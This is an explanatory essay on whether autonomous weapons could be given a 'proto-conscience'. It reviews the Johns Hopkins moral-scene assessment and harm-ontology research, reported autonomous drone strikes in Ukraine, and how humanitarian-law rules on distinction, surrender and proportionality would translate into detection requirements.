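# Can an autonomous weapon have a "proto-conscience"? Moral salience detection, moral agency and responsibility for lethal decisions

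## Autonomous weapons and the idea of a machine that notices what matters morally

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Navies have used narrow versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Reports from the last few years describe small attack drones that killed people without anyone approving the strike.

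The laws of war assume that when a strike is made, a person can see that an enemy soldier has dropped his rifle, or that the bus behind the tank is full, and hold fire because of it. An autonomous weapon has no such person at the moment of the strike. In 2019, researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military, proposed giving AI systems a "proto-conscience", meaning an ability to pick out what matters morally in a scene before any reasoning about what to do. This raises the technical question of whether software can do this reliably and the philosophical question of what it would amount to if it could. Both questions require some terms to be defined first.

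### From sensor to strike

A targeting system senses, classifies, decides and acts. First, a camera, radar or infrared sensor records what is in front of the weapon. Software, today usually a neural network trained on thousands of labeled images, then sorts parts of the recording into categories such as "truck" or "person" and gives each label a confidence score. The system decides in the thin sense that a program checks the label against conditions that people set beforehand, such as the type of target and the area. Finally, the weapon fires or, if it is an attack drone, flies into the target.

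An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a target will strike on the basis of that mistake unless something stops it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missile launches and reported them with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the warning implausible and reported a malfunction. The doubt came from a human who reviewed the classification before any response, not from the system's programming. In discussions of autonomous weapons, systems are sorted by where, if anywhere, a human has this role.

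With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each strike. One example is a Ukrainian interceptor drone built to bring down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, announced a successful combat test in the Kharkiv region in June 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026), the operator picks a target on a screen and clicks once, and the drone flies out, recognizes the Shahed and homes in on it. Fedorov said that the technology automates 95 percent of the interception. The operator still chooses the target and orders the strike.

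With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can strike without a command while a person watches and can veto the strike. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on US Navy ships, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own, though the crew can switch it off. The missile may arrive within seconds, so the crew has little time to do so.

With a human *out of* the loop, a person only activates the weapon. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars whose signals it picks up. People launch it and choose the area, but not the particular radar. These are modes of operation more than kinds of machine, and an army could run the same weapon in all of them.

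### What the law asks a soldier to see

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, bear directly on what such a weapon would have to detect.

*Distinction* is the rule that soldiers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. A patrol may fire on an enemy mortar crew but not on a farmer plowing the next field. If the farmer takes up a rifle and joins the fighting, he loses that protection for as long as he takes part, so a person's status can change with their actions.

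*Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An army may blow up an ammunition truck on an empty road, but it might have to leave the same truck alone if it is parked outside a full school.

A person who has surrendered, has been captured, or is too wounded or sick to fight is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". The law forbids attacking such people as long as they attempt no hostile act and do not try to escape. For example, soldiers who storm a trench may not shoot a wounded man in it who can no longer fight.

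A camera could help more with some of these rules than with others. It can show raised hands, but it may not show whether the man in the field is a farmer. No image can show military advantage, because that depends on what the commander is trying to achieve.

### Noticing, judging and answering

Philosophers call a being a *moral agent* if it can act for moral reasons and others can rightly praise or blame it for what it does. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. Most adults are both, while a newborn is a patient but not yet an agent, since people can wrong it but nobody blames it. Civilians near a strike are moral patients, whatever one thinks of the weapon's moral status.

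A feature of a situation is *morally salient* if it bears on what ought to be done. Whether a given feature is salient depends on the situation. The paint on a vehicle usually does not matter morally, but a red cross painted on an ambulance can determine whether anyone may shoot at it.

These terms distinguish three abilities that people tend to confuse in debates about machine ethics. Suppose a soldier in a trench drops a rifle and raises both hands.

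A machine notices that feature when it produces an output, such as the label "hands raised", that varies with what is really there and that other parts of the system can use. Calling this noticing does not imply that the machine experiences anything.

Judging is working out what to do about the feature. This includes deciding whether the gesture is a surrender or a ruse, and whether the order to clear the trench still stands. Someone who judges well holds fire here because the soldier has surrendered.

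A party is answerable for an act when other people can fairly demand reasons for it and can blame that party if the reasons turn out to be bad.

Noticing what matters morally, judging what to do about it and being answerable for the result can occur separately. A smoke alarm detects something of great moral importance but cannot judge whom to wake first. A frightened recruit may see the raised hands and shoot anyway. A commander who never saw the trench may still have to answer for what happened in it, having given the order or neglected the unit's training. The word "conscience" makes these abilities easy to confuse, because a person with a conscience normally has all of them. A machine might have only the first, so a demonstration that it detects surrendering soldiers would not show whether it can judge what to do or be answerable for what it does.

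### Reported use up to late 2026

Counting autonomous weapons is difficult, partly because states have not agreed on what they are. The UN's disarmament office acknowledges that no accepted definition exists, as InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes. The draft text that governments were negotiating in Geneva in early 2026 describes systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint. The main issue in most of the reports below is whether a system selects its own targets.

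A UN panel reported in 2021 that the first autonomous drone attack may already have taken place in Libya, according to NDTV, but this was never fully confirmed.

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist published a more specific claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they attacked whatever they found in a set area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes the manufacturer as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. A Ukrainian commander told reporters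 that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the killings as fact, while Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies them with "if true". The qualification is safer because the main witness is a manufacturer describing its own product.

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, describes a small Molniya drone that people had programmed to fly to a particular gas station. Ukrainian officers and drone experts said it was meant to pick its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

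The evidence that the drones were autonomous varies in strength. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, that the group of about six was transmitting no radio signals, and that each drone investigators opened contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that no pilot was controlling the drones by radio. They do not show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. The evidence for that claim is code that Ukrainian officials say they read off the unencrypted module and that, they say, revealed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The article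 does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

Even if every detail is right, people could disagree about how much the machine selected. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". A human picked the gas station, and the software was to pick the tank. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because no human picked the final point of impact or could call the strike off.

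It may not have been the first such case. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. Yet her April 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, had concluded that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept developing its use despite civilian casualties. Both statements can be true if those casualties were injuries or undocumented deaths. Here too, the evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian analysis of captured drones, which found computing power on board and no parts for communicating with an operator. Ukraine's military intelligence published its first details of the V2U in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details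 Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported them with the same caution about whether they were true.

Ukraine has its own program. Fedorov said that its forces were testing systems that select targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks. The Straits Times opinion column *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) says that autonomous Hornet drones struck many targets around Mariupol in June 2026 without human intervention, but it presents this only as a report.

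None of this amounts to mass use. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side had used AI drones at scale. Since then, a narrower kind of software has spread, which locks on to a target for the last stretch of the flight after a human operator has chosen it. The United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons by late August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), published the day after the Zaporizhzhia story. In November, when UN talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to keep talking, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that even activists campaigning for a treaty spoke of deployment in "some select instances" and no widespread rollout. Cost is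 unlikely to hold the technology back for long if a computer worth a few hundred dollars can run it.

### The question

Opponents of autonomous weapons say that without a human in the loop, the weapons will fail to tell civilians from combatants. Some of the experts in Kramer's report argue instead that the law should one day require such systems, because an artillery shell hits whatever is there, whereas a weapon with a camera and a classifier can at least check before it strikes. This argument holds only if the weapon checks for the right things. A network trained only to find propane tanks would give the same output for an empty forecourt as for a crowded one. Adding a detector for people would let the program distinguish the two, which is the appeal of a proto-conscience.

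The gas station case also suggests some limits of such a detector. The drone hit a wall, and detecting bystanders doesn't prevent a crash. Local air defense officials say that Russia was deliberately aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and tanks. If so, the principle of distinction was violated when the drone was programmed, before takeoff, and the people responsible had little use for a component that holds fire.

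To judge whether a targeting system can notice what matters morally, one must first understand what the Johns Hopkins researchers proposed, then work out what a system in a war would have to notice. Any list of such features reflects values, so somebody has to say whose values they are and how to write them down without importing bias. The next questions are how well existing methods detect these features in images, and what kind of test would justify the claim that a given system does. The link between detection and the decision to fire matters as much as the detector, because a warning protects people only if it affects that decision. These questions need answers before it is useful to ask whether the machine has come any closer to being a moral agent, and who is responsible when it kills someone it should have spared.

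## The Johns Hopkins proposal, step by step

The proto-conscience takes up one paragraph and one figure in *Designing Robots for the Battlefield* (Swett, Hahn and Llorens, 2021), a survey of military robots. Most of the chapter covers drones, robotic tanks, air defenses and the limits of the AI in them. Swett, Hahn and Llorens wrote it in 2019 for the book *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*, which draws in part on the concluding statement of a conference that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences held at the Vatican on May 16 and 17, 2019.

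Swett and colleagues divide a robot's work into perceiving, deciding, acting and teaming with others, and they place the proto-conscience at the perceiving stage. They acknowledge that this stage was weak. In some studies, vision software already classified people and objects as well as humans did. But it struggled to follow one person through changing light, to recognize what people were doing and to predict what they would do next, so a robot could not reliably tell friend from foe. In the paragraph on the proto-conscience, they admit that even telling living people from objects was a challenge. The proposal was therefore a research aim that depended on abilities they said did not yet exist. The chapter also describes other projects at the laboratory, such as a watchdog program that takes control when a robot's behavior goes out of bounds.

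The idea came from Ariel Greenberg, a scientist at the laboratory. The chapter cites Greenberg's 2018 work for both the paragraph and the figure. The laboratory pursued the idea with the Johns Hopkins Berman Institute of Bioethics, and Greenberg gave a later account in *Deciding Machines* (2020), a chapter of the collection *Human-Machine Shared Contexts*. Greenberg objects that image-labeling software takes no account of moral concerns. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it may return the labels "child", "pan", "stove" and "floor" without marking the child as someone who can suffer or the pan as something that can hurt the child. Greenberg proposes moral-scene assessment, in which a machine identifies the people in a scene, their vulnerabilities and the things that could harm them.

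### Three questions from Asimov's First Law

The method starts from the first of the three laws that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The law begins "A robot may not injure a human being" and also forbids robots to let people come to harm through inaction. Greenberg grants that Asimov asserted the laws for narrative effect but finds the opening clause a practical place to begin. To follow it, a machine would need some way of telling what a human being is, what counts as an injury to one, and what can cause such an injury.

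Greenberg asks for a system that detects minds that may suffer, which is harder than drawing boxes around people in pictures, as common software already does. In 2023, Greenberg and Marble wrote in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* that machines could not yet recognize personhood, even if they could tell humans from other species. In practice, a system has to rely on outward signs such as shape, warmth and movement, which will sometimes mislead it. Going by shape, for example, it could mistake a mannequin in a shop window for a person or miss someone asleep under a blanket.

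A photograph doesn't show what counts as an injury, so someone has to supply facts about people, such as that skin burns, airways can close and old bones break easily. The system also needs to know which properties of objects can cause injury, such as heat, sharp edges or weight at speed. Greenberg also wants it to identify objects that help people, such as a walker, because a robot that carries one off endangers its owner without touching her.

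As a rule of conduct, the First Law would forbid any armed robot to fire at a person, but Swett and colleagues use it as Greenberg does, to work out what a machine must perceive before any rule about harm can apply to it. A rule that permits attacks on combatants and forbids attacks on civilians depends on the same three answers, and also on telling the two groups apart. The First Law doesn't help with that distinction because it protects everyone alike.

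### How the graph finds a hazard

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, came closer to a design. The five authors are Greenberg, a second scientist from the laboratory, two researchers from the Berman Institute and a philosopher at Temple University. Their account centers on a *harm ontology*. In computing, an ontology is a structured catalogue of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A harm ontology catalogues kinds of harm and links attributes of objects to the vulnerabilities of persons.

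Greenberg has been building this catalogue as a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes stand for things or properties and the links between them stand for relations. Other researchers already use such graphs to work out what an object allows someone to do, for example that a person can sit on a chair. The harm ontology adds the links needed to work out what an object could do to someone. The process runs as follows:

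1. Computer vision software picks out the objects in a scene and their attributes, such as "hot" or "sharp".
2. The software also picks out each person and that person's particular vulnerabilities.
3. The graph connects attributes to the harms they can cause, and those harms to the vulnerabilities of the people present. An unbroken chain from an object to a person is a potential hazard, and it identifies who is at risk.
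4. The system passes the hazards on for reasoning about what to do.

According to Hutler and colleagues, dangerousness is "not an intrinsic property of an object" but an inference about an object and a person together. They put this in words, but the structure is easier to see as a rule with one place for an object *o* and another for a person *p*:

danger(*o*, *p*) holds if *o* has some attribute *a*, *p* has some vulnerability *v*, *a* can cause harm through *v*, and *p* is exposed to *a*.

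Under the two-place rule, a knife in an empty kitchen endangers nobody until someone enters, while a grape on a nursery floor endangers a baby because it is the size of a baby's airway. A system using the simplest alternative, a list of dangerous objects, would raise an alarm over the knife and ignore the grape.

Engineers outside Johns Hopkins have developed similar structures. *EMBGuard* (2026), on guardrails for robots, turns written descriptions of hazards into short triplets that record an object's state or its position next to something else. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) has a model describe a laboratory as a graph before judging whether the scene is hazardous.

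### A kitchen, worked through

An invented scene shows what each step contributes. A care robot works in the home of an eighty-year-old woman with brittle bones. Her two-year-old grandson is visiting. She is frying fish, the pan's handle sticks out over the edge of the stove, and a marble lies on the floor.

The vision software first has to find two people, a pan and a marble, and then identify their attributes. A camera can show that the marble is small, hard and round, but an ordinary camera does not record heat. The system must therefore either infer from the lit burner that the oil is hot or carry an infrared sensor.

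The vulnerabilities are harder to identify from an image. Everyone's skin burns, so the ontology can attach that vulnerability to any person the software finds. A toddler also has a narrow airway, puts things in his mouth and cannot foresee what will happen if he pulls on the handle. The system can attach all of this to the label "small child", if the label is right. The woman's brittle bones are not visible, so either someone enters the condition from her medical record or the system guesses it from her apparent age.

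Part of the graph now consists of these triplets: (pan, contains, hot oil), (child, can reach, handle), (hot oil, burns, skin), (child, has, skin). The first two describe this kitchen and come from the sensors. The last two are general knowledge that people put into the ontology beforehand. Together, the four triplets form a chain from the pan to the child. The same procedure gives the other entries below.

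| Object and attribute | Hazard to the grandson | Hazard to the grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Pan with hot oil, handle sticking out | Severe burns if he pulls the handle | Burns from a splash |
| Marble, small enough to swallow | Choking | Hardly any |
| Marble, hard and round underfoot | A tumble | A fall that could break her hip |
| Robot, heavy and moving | A knock or a pinched finger | A fall if it bumps her walker |

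When the boy goes home, the choking hazard disappears although the marble has not changed. The marble can still break his grandmother's hip.

The robot has to appear in its own graph because the clause Greenberg started from is about injuries that a robot causes. At the Moscow Open, a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger. Greenberg and Marble attribute such accidents to engineers building machines for capability and leaving the judgment to people. In the table's terms, the robot's grip was an attribute, the child's finger was a vulnerability, and a harm ontology would have had to connect them.

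The scene also shows two ways the method can fail. If the camera misses the marble behind a chair leg, the system will miss the hazard even if its ontology covers choking. If nobody has linked small objects to airways in the ontology, the system can detect the marble and still report no choking hazard. Better cameras or vision software can reduce the first problem, but the second requires someone to notice that the ontology is incomplete.

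At the end of this process the robot has a list of hazards but hasn't decided what to do about them. It could pick up the marble, turn the handle inward, warn the woman or keep out of the way. In Greenberg's account, the machine chooses an appropriate way of interacting with each entity in the scene, then reasons about possible harms with an ontology that fits the entity. These steps don't determine which hazard the robot should deal with first, or whether it should deal with all of them.

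### Four challenges

Hutler and colleagues examine what it would take for a robot to act well on such a list. They start with nonmaleficence, the medical principle of "do no harm", because almost everyone would accept it as part of an ethics for care robots. They define it as forbidding an agent to cause harm directly, and it treats letting harm happen as less serious. It would not permit killing one person to save five. They point out that Asimov's First Law blurs this distinction because it forbids robots both to injure people and to let them come to harm. They argue that even the narrower principle raises conceptual, technical, moral and political challenges.

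The conceptual challenge is to decide which harms a robot is responsible for. Hutler and colleagues call this its "sphere of responsibility", and it depends on the robot's task and abilities. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing an accident on the second floor, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive the accident. Once a robot has taken on a task, failing to act can also count as causing harm. Their example is a surgical robot that causes an infection by leaving a sponge inside a patient. In the kitchen, the robot's job is to look after the grandmother. If she has also asked it to watch the boy and it rolls away, it has arguably helped to cause his burns. If nobody gave it that task, it is less clear whether the robot helped to cause them, and the graph does not settle the question.

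The technical challenge is to write the harm ontology, which has to separate harms from minor physical effects. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe causes a moment's inconvenience, while a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away a shopper's cane may cause a serious injury. The ontology is also meant to cover emotional, financial, reputational and cultural harms, as well as harms to dignity. The proposal cites research in which elderly patients became as attached to AIBO, a robotic dog, as to real animals, so a robot could distress someone without touching them. A camera can detect a marble by its size and shape, but it is hard to say what it should look for in these cases. Whether a remark is an insult, for example, depends on what was said, to whom and in front of whom.

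Even a complete list of harms would leave a moral challenge, because some harms are acceptable in context. A surgical robot, for example, must treat the incision needed to reach an organ as permissible and a nicked artery as a mistake, although both are cuts. A robot's responsibility to prevent harm also depends on who is at risk. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but may not be responsible for the risks that a competent adult chooses to take.

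That answer assumes that she is competent. If she has dementia and forgets that the stove is on, the same scene calls for a different response, and her appearance may not show which case it is. Hutler and colleagues discuss a principle from earlier work by Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson that a health worker should sometimes challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous. They doubt that a robot should make that assessment, and want robots to recognize a potential harm and hand the decision to a human partner. This works in a home where a nurse or relative can answer a call, but a weapon without a human in the loop has nobody to hand the decision to.

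The political challenge concerns trade-offs that affect everyone, such as between facial recognition and privacy. A robot that knew about the woman's bones and recognized her grandson would protect them better, but it would need her medical record and a camera running in her kitchen. Hutler and colleagues say that society should settle such questions through democratic institutions, after research into what the people concerned need and value.

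They add that robots should be able to explain their decisions, at least to a technician, which makes each challenge harder. Here the graph has an advantage over a neural network that goes straight from an image to a danger score. The chain from hot oil to skin to the child within reach of the handle is already an explanation. If the robot gets it wrong, a technician can look for the faulty link and correct it.

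### What the authors do not claim

Greenberg and Marble, who developed the idea of a "proto-conscience", do not claim to be building a moral agent, although the word suggests the beginnings of one. They describe moral agency as the capacity to choose freely, to deliberate about what one ought to do, and to understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. They call this "a much higher bar" than machines need to clear and are not sure that machines will ever clear it. They aim instead for "ethical agency", which roughly means that a machine has the perception, knowledge and social understanding to take moral patients into account. They note that a machine cannot feel vulnerable and has nothing to lose, so it has no natural sense of what hurts a person. Greenberg's harm ontology is an attempt to make up for this by writing down human vulnerabilities.

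Hutler and colleagues introduce the term "robot responsibility" for the range of harms that a robot should avoid causing, and they say explicitly that they are not proposing to hold robots morally or legally responsible. They also give the technology a more modest nickname, "moral vision".

Part of this caution goes back to *Artificial intelligence in service of human needs* (2020), in which three of the five authors, Rieder, Hutler and Mathews, argued that an ethics for machines has to fit the capacities machines actually have. Hutler and colleagues develop the point by calling present and near-future robots "semi-autonomous agents". People teach children morality through examples and expect them to work out the general principles as they grow up. Hutler and colleagues say current robots lack the potential to develop in this way and are in some respects closer to trained dogs. A robot that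 learned from examples meant for humans might extract principles that suit a human but not a robot, such as the Andersons' principle about challenging patients.

The researchers do not describe a weapon in the field either. Swett and colleagues present moral-scene assessment as research, and Hutler and colleagues mention autonomous weapons only in passing, as a technology that armies have already deployed. Greenberg and Marble discuss these weapons briefly and without enthusiasm. They describe them as machines that are set to fire under certain conditions, cannot hold back once those conditions are met, and cannot weigh any factor they were not programmed to assess. They therefore consider such weapons more automated than autonomous.

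By 2023 the work had moved toward health care, where "do no harm" is easier to defend. Hutler and colleagues argue that a doctor may not hand a task to a robot if doing so would violate the doctor's own obligations, and for doctors "do no harm" is a minimum standard. It cannot be one for weapons, which exist to do harm. A surgical robot also has to separate permitted harm from forbidden harm, but its patient has normally consented to the incision and stands to benefit from it. Neither is true of someone in the path of a missile, so the justification for harming them has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the laws of war. The graph could carry over to weapons more easily than the ethics, since blast and shrapnel injure people through the same vulnerabilities whoever they are.

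### Work since 2023

Hutler and colleagues describe their research as theoretical and say they neither generated nor analyzed any datasets. Some of them were still developing the moral-scene assessment technology at the time. The most recent work in this line, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, addresses how to fill the ontology.

Their method relies on what they call thick harm verbs, such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates something. "Poison" describes a substance entering a body and implies that this is bad for the victim. Jebari and Greenberg propose analyzing such verbs to identify the objects, properties, mechanisms and circumstances they imply. "Puncture", for example, implies something pointed, enough force behind it and a surface that gives way. Human analysts do this with the help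 of large language models and produce a specification of the features that a system should track.

This addresses the failure in which the system detects the marble but does not connect small objects with choking. An analyst who works through the verb "choke" will identify objects small enough to enter an airway. The method would be less useful where a language has no convenient verb for a harm, or where people disagree about whether something is a harm. It also produces only a list of things to detect, so somebody still has to build a detector and measure how often it is right.

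The laboratory has also made progress on robot perception in general. Johns Hopkins APL's *Training Robots to Plan and React Like Humans* described a project called Full Scene Extraction, which uses large AI models to help robots make sense of unfamiliar surroundings. A robot told to hide while moving along a tree-lined path should work out for itself that it can go behind a tree or under a bush. The researchers said that robots could now do on the first try a task that once took several weeks of simulated practice. They were training the models on military concepts and listed casualty extraction and building clearing among the possible uses, but the system was still in development.

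Software of this kind could perform the first steps of moral-scene assessment, because it identifies objects and relates them to a task. But the announcement mentions neither moral salience nor a harm ontology. A robot that recognizes a bush as a place to hide is relating the bush to its own task, but moral-scene assessment requires it to relate objects to people's vulnerabilities. As of late 2026, the Johns Hopkins researchers do not appear to have published data on how often a moral-scene assessment system finds the people at risk in a scene, or any account of one running on a robot.

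## Specifying what a targeting system would have to notice

A care robot's harm ontology starts from the ways people get hurt at home, whereas a targeting system would need a list of features that count against firing. Lawyers have already written much of that list. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out rules on distinction, proportionality and the protection of people hors de combat. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Many of its rules still bind those states as customary law.

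An engineer could read the protocol as a specification, because a weapon cannot comply with a protection unless something detects the condition that triggers it. There are three kinds of condition. A camera can record a *visible* condition, such as a red cross on a truck. An *inferred* condition, such as surrender, also depends on things the camera does not record, such as intent. An *evaluative* condition, such as excessive harm, requires a value judgment even when all the facts are known.

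| Feature | Kind | Rule in Protocol I | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross on an ambulance | Visible | Articles 18 and 21 protect medical vehicles and provide for marking them | The emblem is there and is genuine |
| A child | Visible | Article 51 protects civilians, and Article 77 requires special respect for children | The person's rough age |
| Raised hands | Visible | None directly, but evidence of surrender under Article 41 | The position of the arms |
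| Surrender | Inferred | Article 41 forbids attacks on people hors de combat | A clear intention to give up |
| Being out of action through wounds | Inferred | Article 41 | The person can no longer defend himself |
| Direct part in hostilities | Inferred | Article 51 withdraws a civilian's protection for as long as it lasts | What the person is doing, and for whom |
| Excessive civilian harm | Evaluative | Articles 51 and 57 forbid attacks expected to cause it | How the harm compares with the military advantage |
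| Unnecessary suffering | Evaluative | Article 35 forbids weapons and methods that cause it | Whether less harmful means would have done |

### Visible features

The drafters designed some of these features to be easy to see. The sign for civil defense workers and their shelters is a blue triangle on an orange background, and three bright orange circles in a row can mark a dam or a nuclear power station. A neural network could learn these signs much as it learns road signs. But a sign is only evidence of protection. The protocol expressly protects a dam even without the circles, and an army can paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, although the protocol forbids it.

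Children wear nothing that identifies them as children, but a camera can usually show that a person is small. This is strong evidence that the person is a civilian, though not proof. Some armed groups recruit children, and a fifteen-year-old firing a machine gun is taking a direct part in hostilities.

### Inferred features

Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". A system would have to infer that intention from a visible gesture, such as raised hands, and then keep watching, because a hostile act or an attempt to escape ends the protection. The man could be waving to his comrades. He could also be faking surrender to attack whoever approaches, which the protocol forbids as *perfidy*, the abuse of an enemy's trust in the law's protections.

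A soldier who lays down his arms becomes a prisoner of war only once he is in the enemy's power, but the ban on attacking him covers the time in between, according to a commentary by Michael Cottier that the legal resource Case Matrix Network reproduces. A drone cannot take a prisoner by itself, so when a soldier surrenders to one, this interval lasts until troops arrive.

Wounds raise a similar problem. A soldier lying still in a ditch may be unconscious from blood loss, asleep or taking aim. The law protects him if he is unconscious but, on the usual reading, not if he is asleep or taking aim. All three may look alike from above. Article 41 also covers anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat in the circumstances, so a failure to notice is not automatically an excuse. The article doesn't specify whose perception sets the standard. A soldier ten meters away can see and hear things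 that a drone's camera at two hundred meters would miss.

In practice, a system would have to rely on proxies, meaning features that usually accompany the one that matters. Hutler and colleagues make this point about search-and-rescue dogs. A trainer could perhaps teach a dog to go to children before adults as a proxy for judging whose life to prioritize, but could not teach it to make that judgment. Similarly, "both hands above the head" would be a proxy for surrender that covers many cases but misses a man who can't raise a broken arm.

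Direct participation in hostilities may be the hardest of the inferred features. The 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to support one side against the other. Suppose a drone films a man digging beside a road at night. He could be burying a bomb or repairing a water pipe, and the video could look identical until he lowers something into the hole. Even if he plants a bomb on Monday, he is a protected civilian again when he buys bread on Tuesday, provided he belongs to no armed group.

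Sometimes the rules conflict over a feature the system has to infer. Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives an example in *LAWS and the Law* (2024). After a firefight with insurgents, an unmarked civilian car arrives, apparently to collect the wounded. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire, have often allowed them to fire on such cars because they carry no emblem. Yet marked ambulances are protected so that help can reach the wounded, and that reason applies to this car too. But fighters have also used unmarked cars to recover weapons and intelligence. Even a system that could perfectly detect people giving medical care would still need a way to decide which consideration should prevail.

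### Evaluative features

Proportionality compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so "excessive" does not simply mean that the harm is greater than the advantage. A detector can help estimate the harm by counting the people near a bridge, but it cannot estimate the advantage in the same way. If the enemy tanks that were due to cross took another route an hour ago, most of the advantage is gone, although the bridge looks the same. Even someone who knew both quantities exactly would have to judge whether the advantage justified the harm.

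A program could output the word "excessive" only if someone had built in a way to make the comparison. Schieman describes a similar problem with a provision on air and sea operations that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The rule could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is. He cites research in which people judged what is reasonable by social norms and context, so the word may mean different things in different communities.

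Suffering is unnecessary if a less harmful means would have achieved the same military result, and a picture of the injury cannot show that. A drone in flight also has to use whatever warhead people gave it. Preventing unnecessary suffering is therefore mostly up to the people who design, review and choose weapons, and a detector on the weapon could do little to help.

### What to do in doubt

Under Article 50 of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 has a similar rule for places such as schools, houses and churches. If the attacker doubts whether such a place is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

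This is not how a simple image classifier works. Suppose a network gives a man a 60 percent probability of being a fighter and 40 percent of being a civilian. A program that reports the likeliest label would call him a fighter, but on any ordinary meaning of "doubt" the presumption requires the opposite. An engineer could build it in as a threshold:

treat *p* as a lawful target only if the probability that *p* is one, given all the evidence, is at least 1 − *d*.

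Here *d* is the amount of doubt that the attacker may disregard. The protocol gives no figure for it. If *d* is 0.1 and the probabilities are accurate, one in ten of the people who just meet the threshold will not be lawful targets. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, which permits a larger *d* than a literal reading would. Choosing *d* is a moral and legal decision, even if it appears in the software as an ordinary setting.

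Article 41 contains no such presumption for surrender. It requires a clear expression of intent, so an enemy soldier who makes an ambiguous gesture may remain open to attack, whereas doubt about whether someone is a farmer or a fighter protects that person. A specification would therefore need different defaults for surrender and civilian status.

### Can the list be complete?

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, gives the best-known example of how such a list fails. It imagines a robot that follows Asimov's First Law and sees someone holding a knife over a fallen fighter. The person is a surgeon who is about to help, but the robot has no obvious way to tell.

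A programmer could add an exception for people with medical insignia, but that rule would need its own exception for an enemy soldier wearing a stolen armband. Another exception would have to cover a comrade without insignia who is cutting a strap that is choking the wounded man. Lin and colleagues conclude that the robot would have to understand a great deal about context, exceptions to rules and human psychology, and that someone would have to update its knowledge regularly. The example concerns noticing as well as judging, because a robot that detects only "knife" and "person on the ground" has missed what matters most about the scene.

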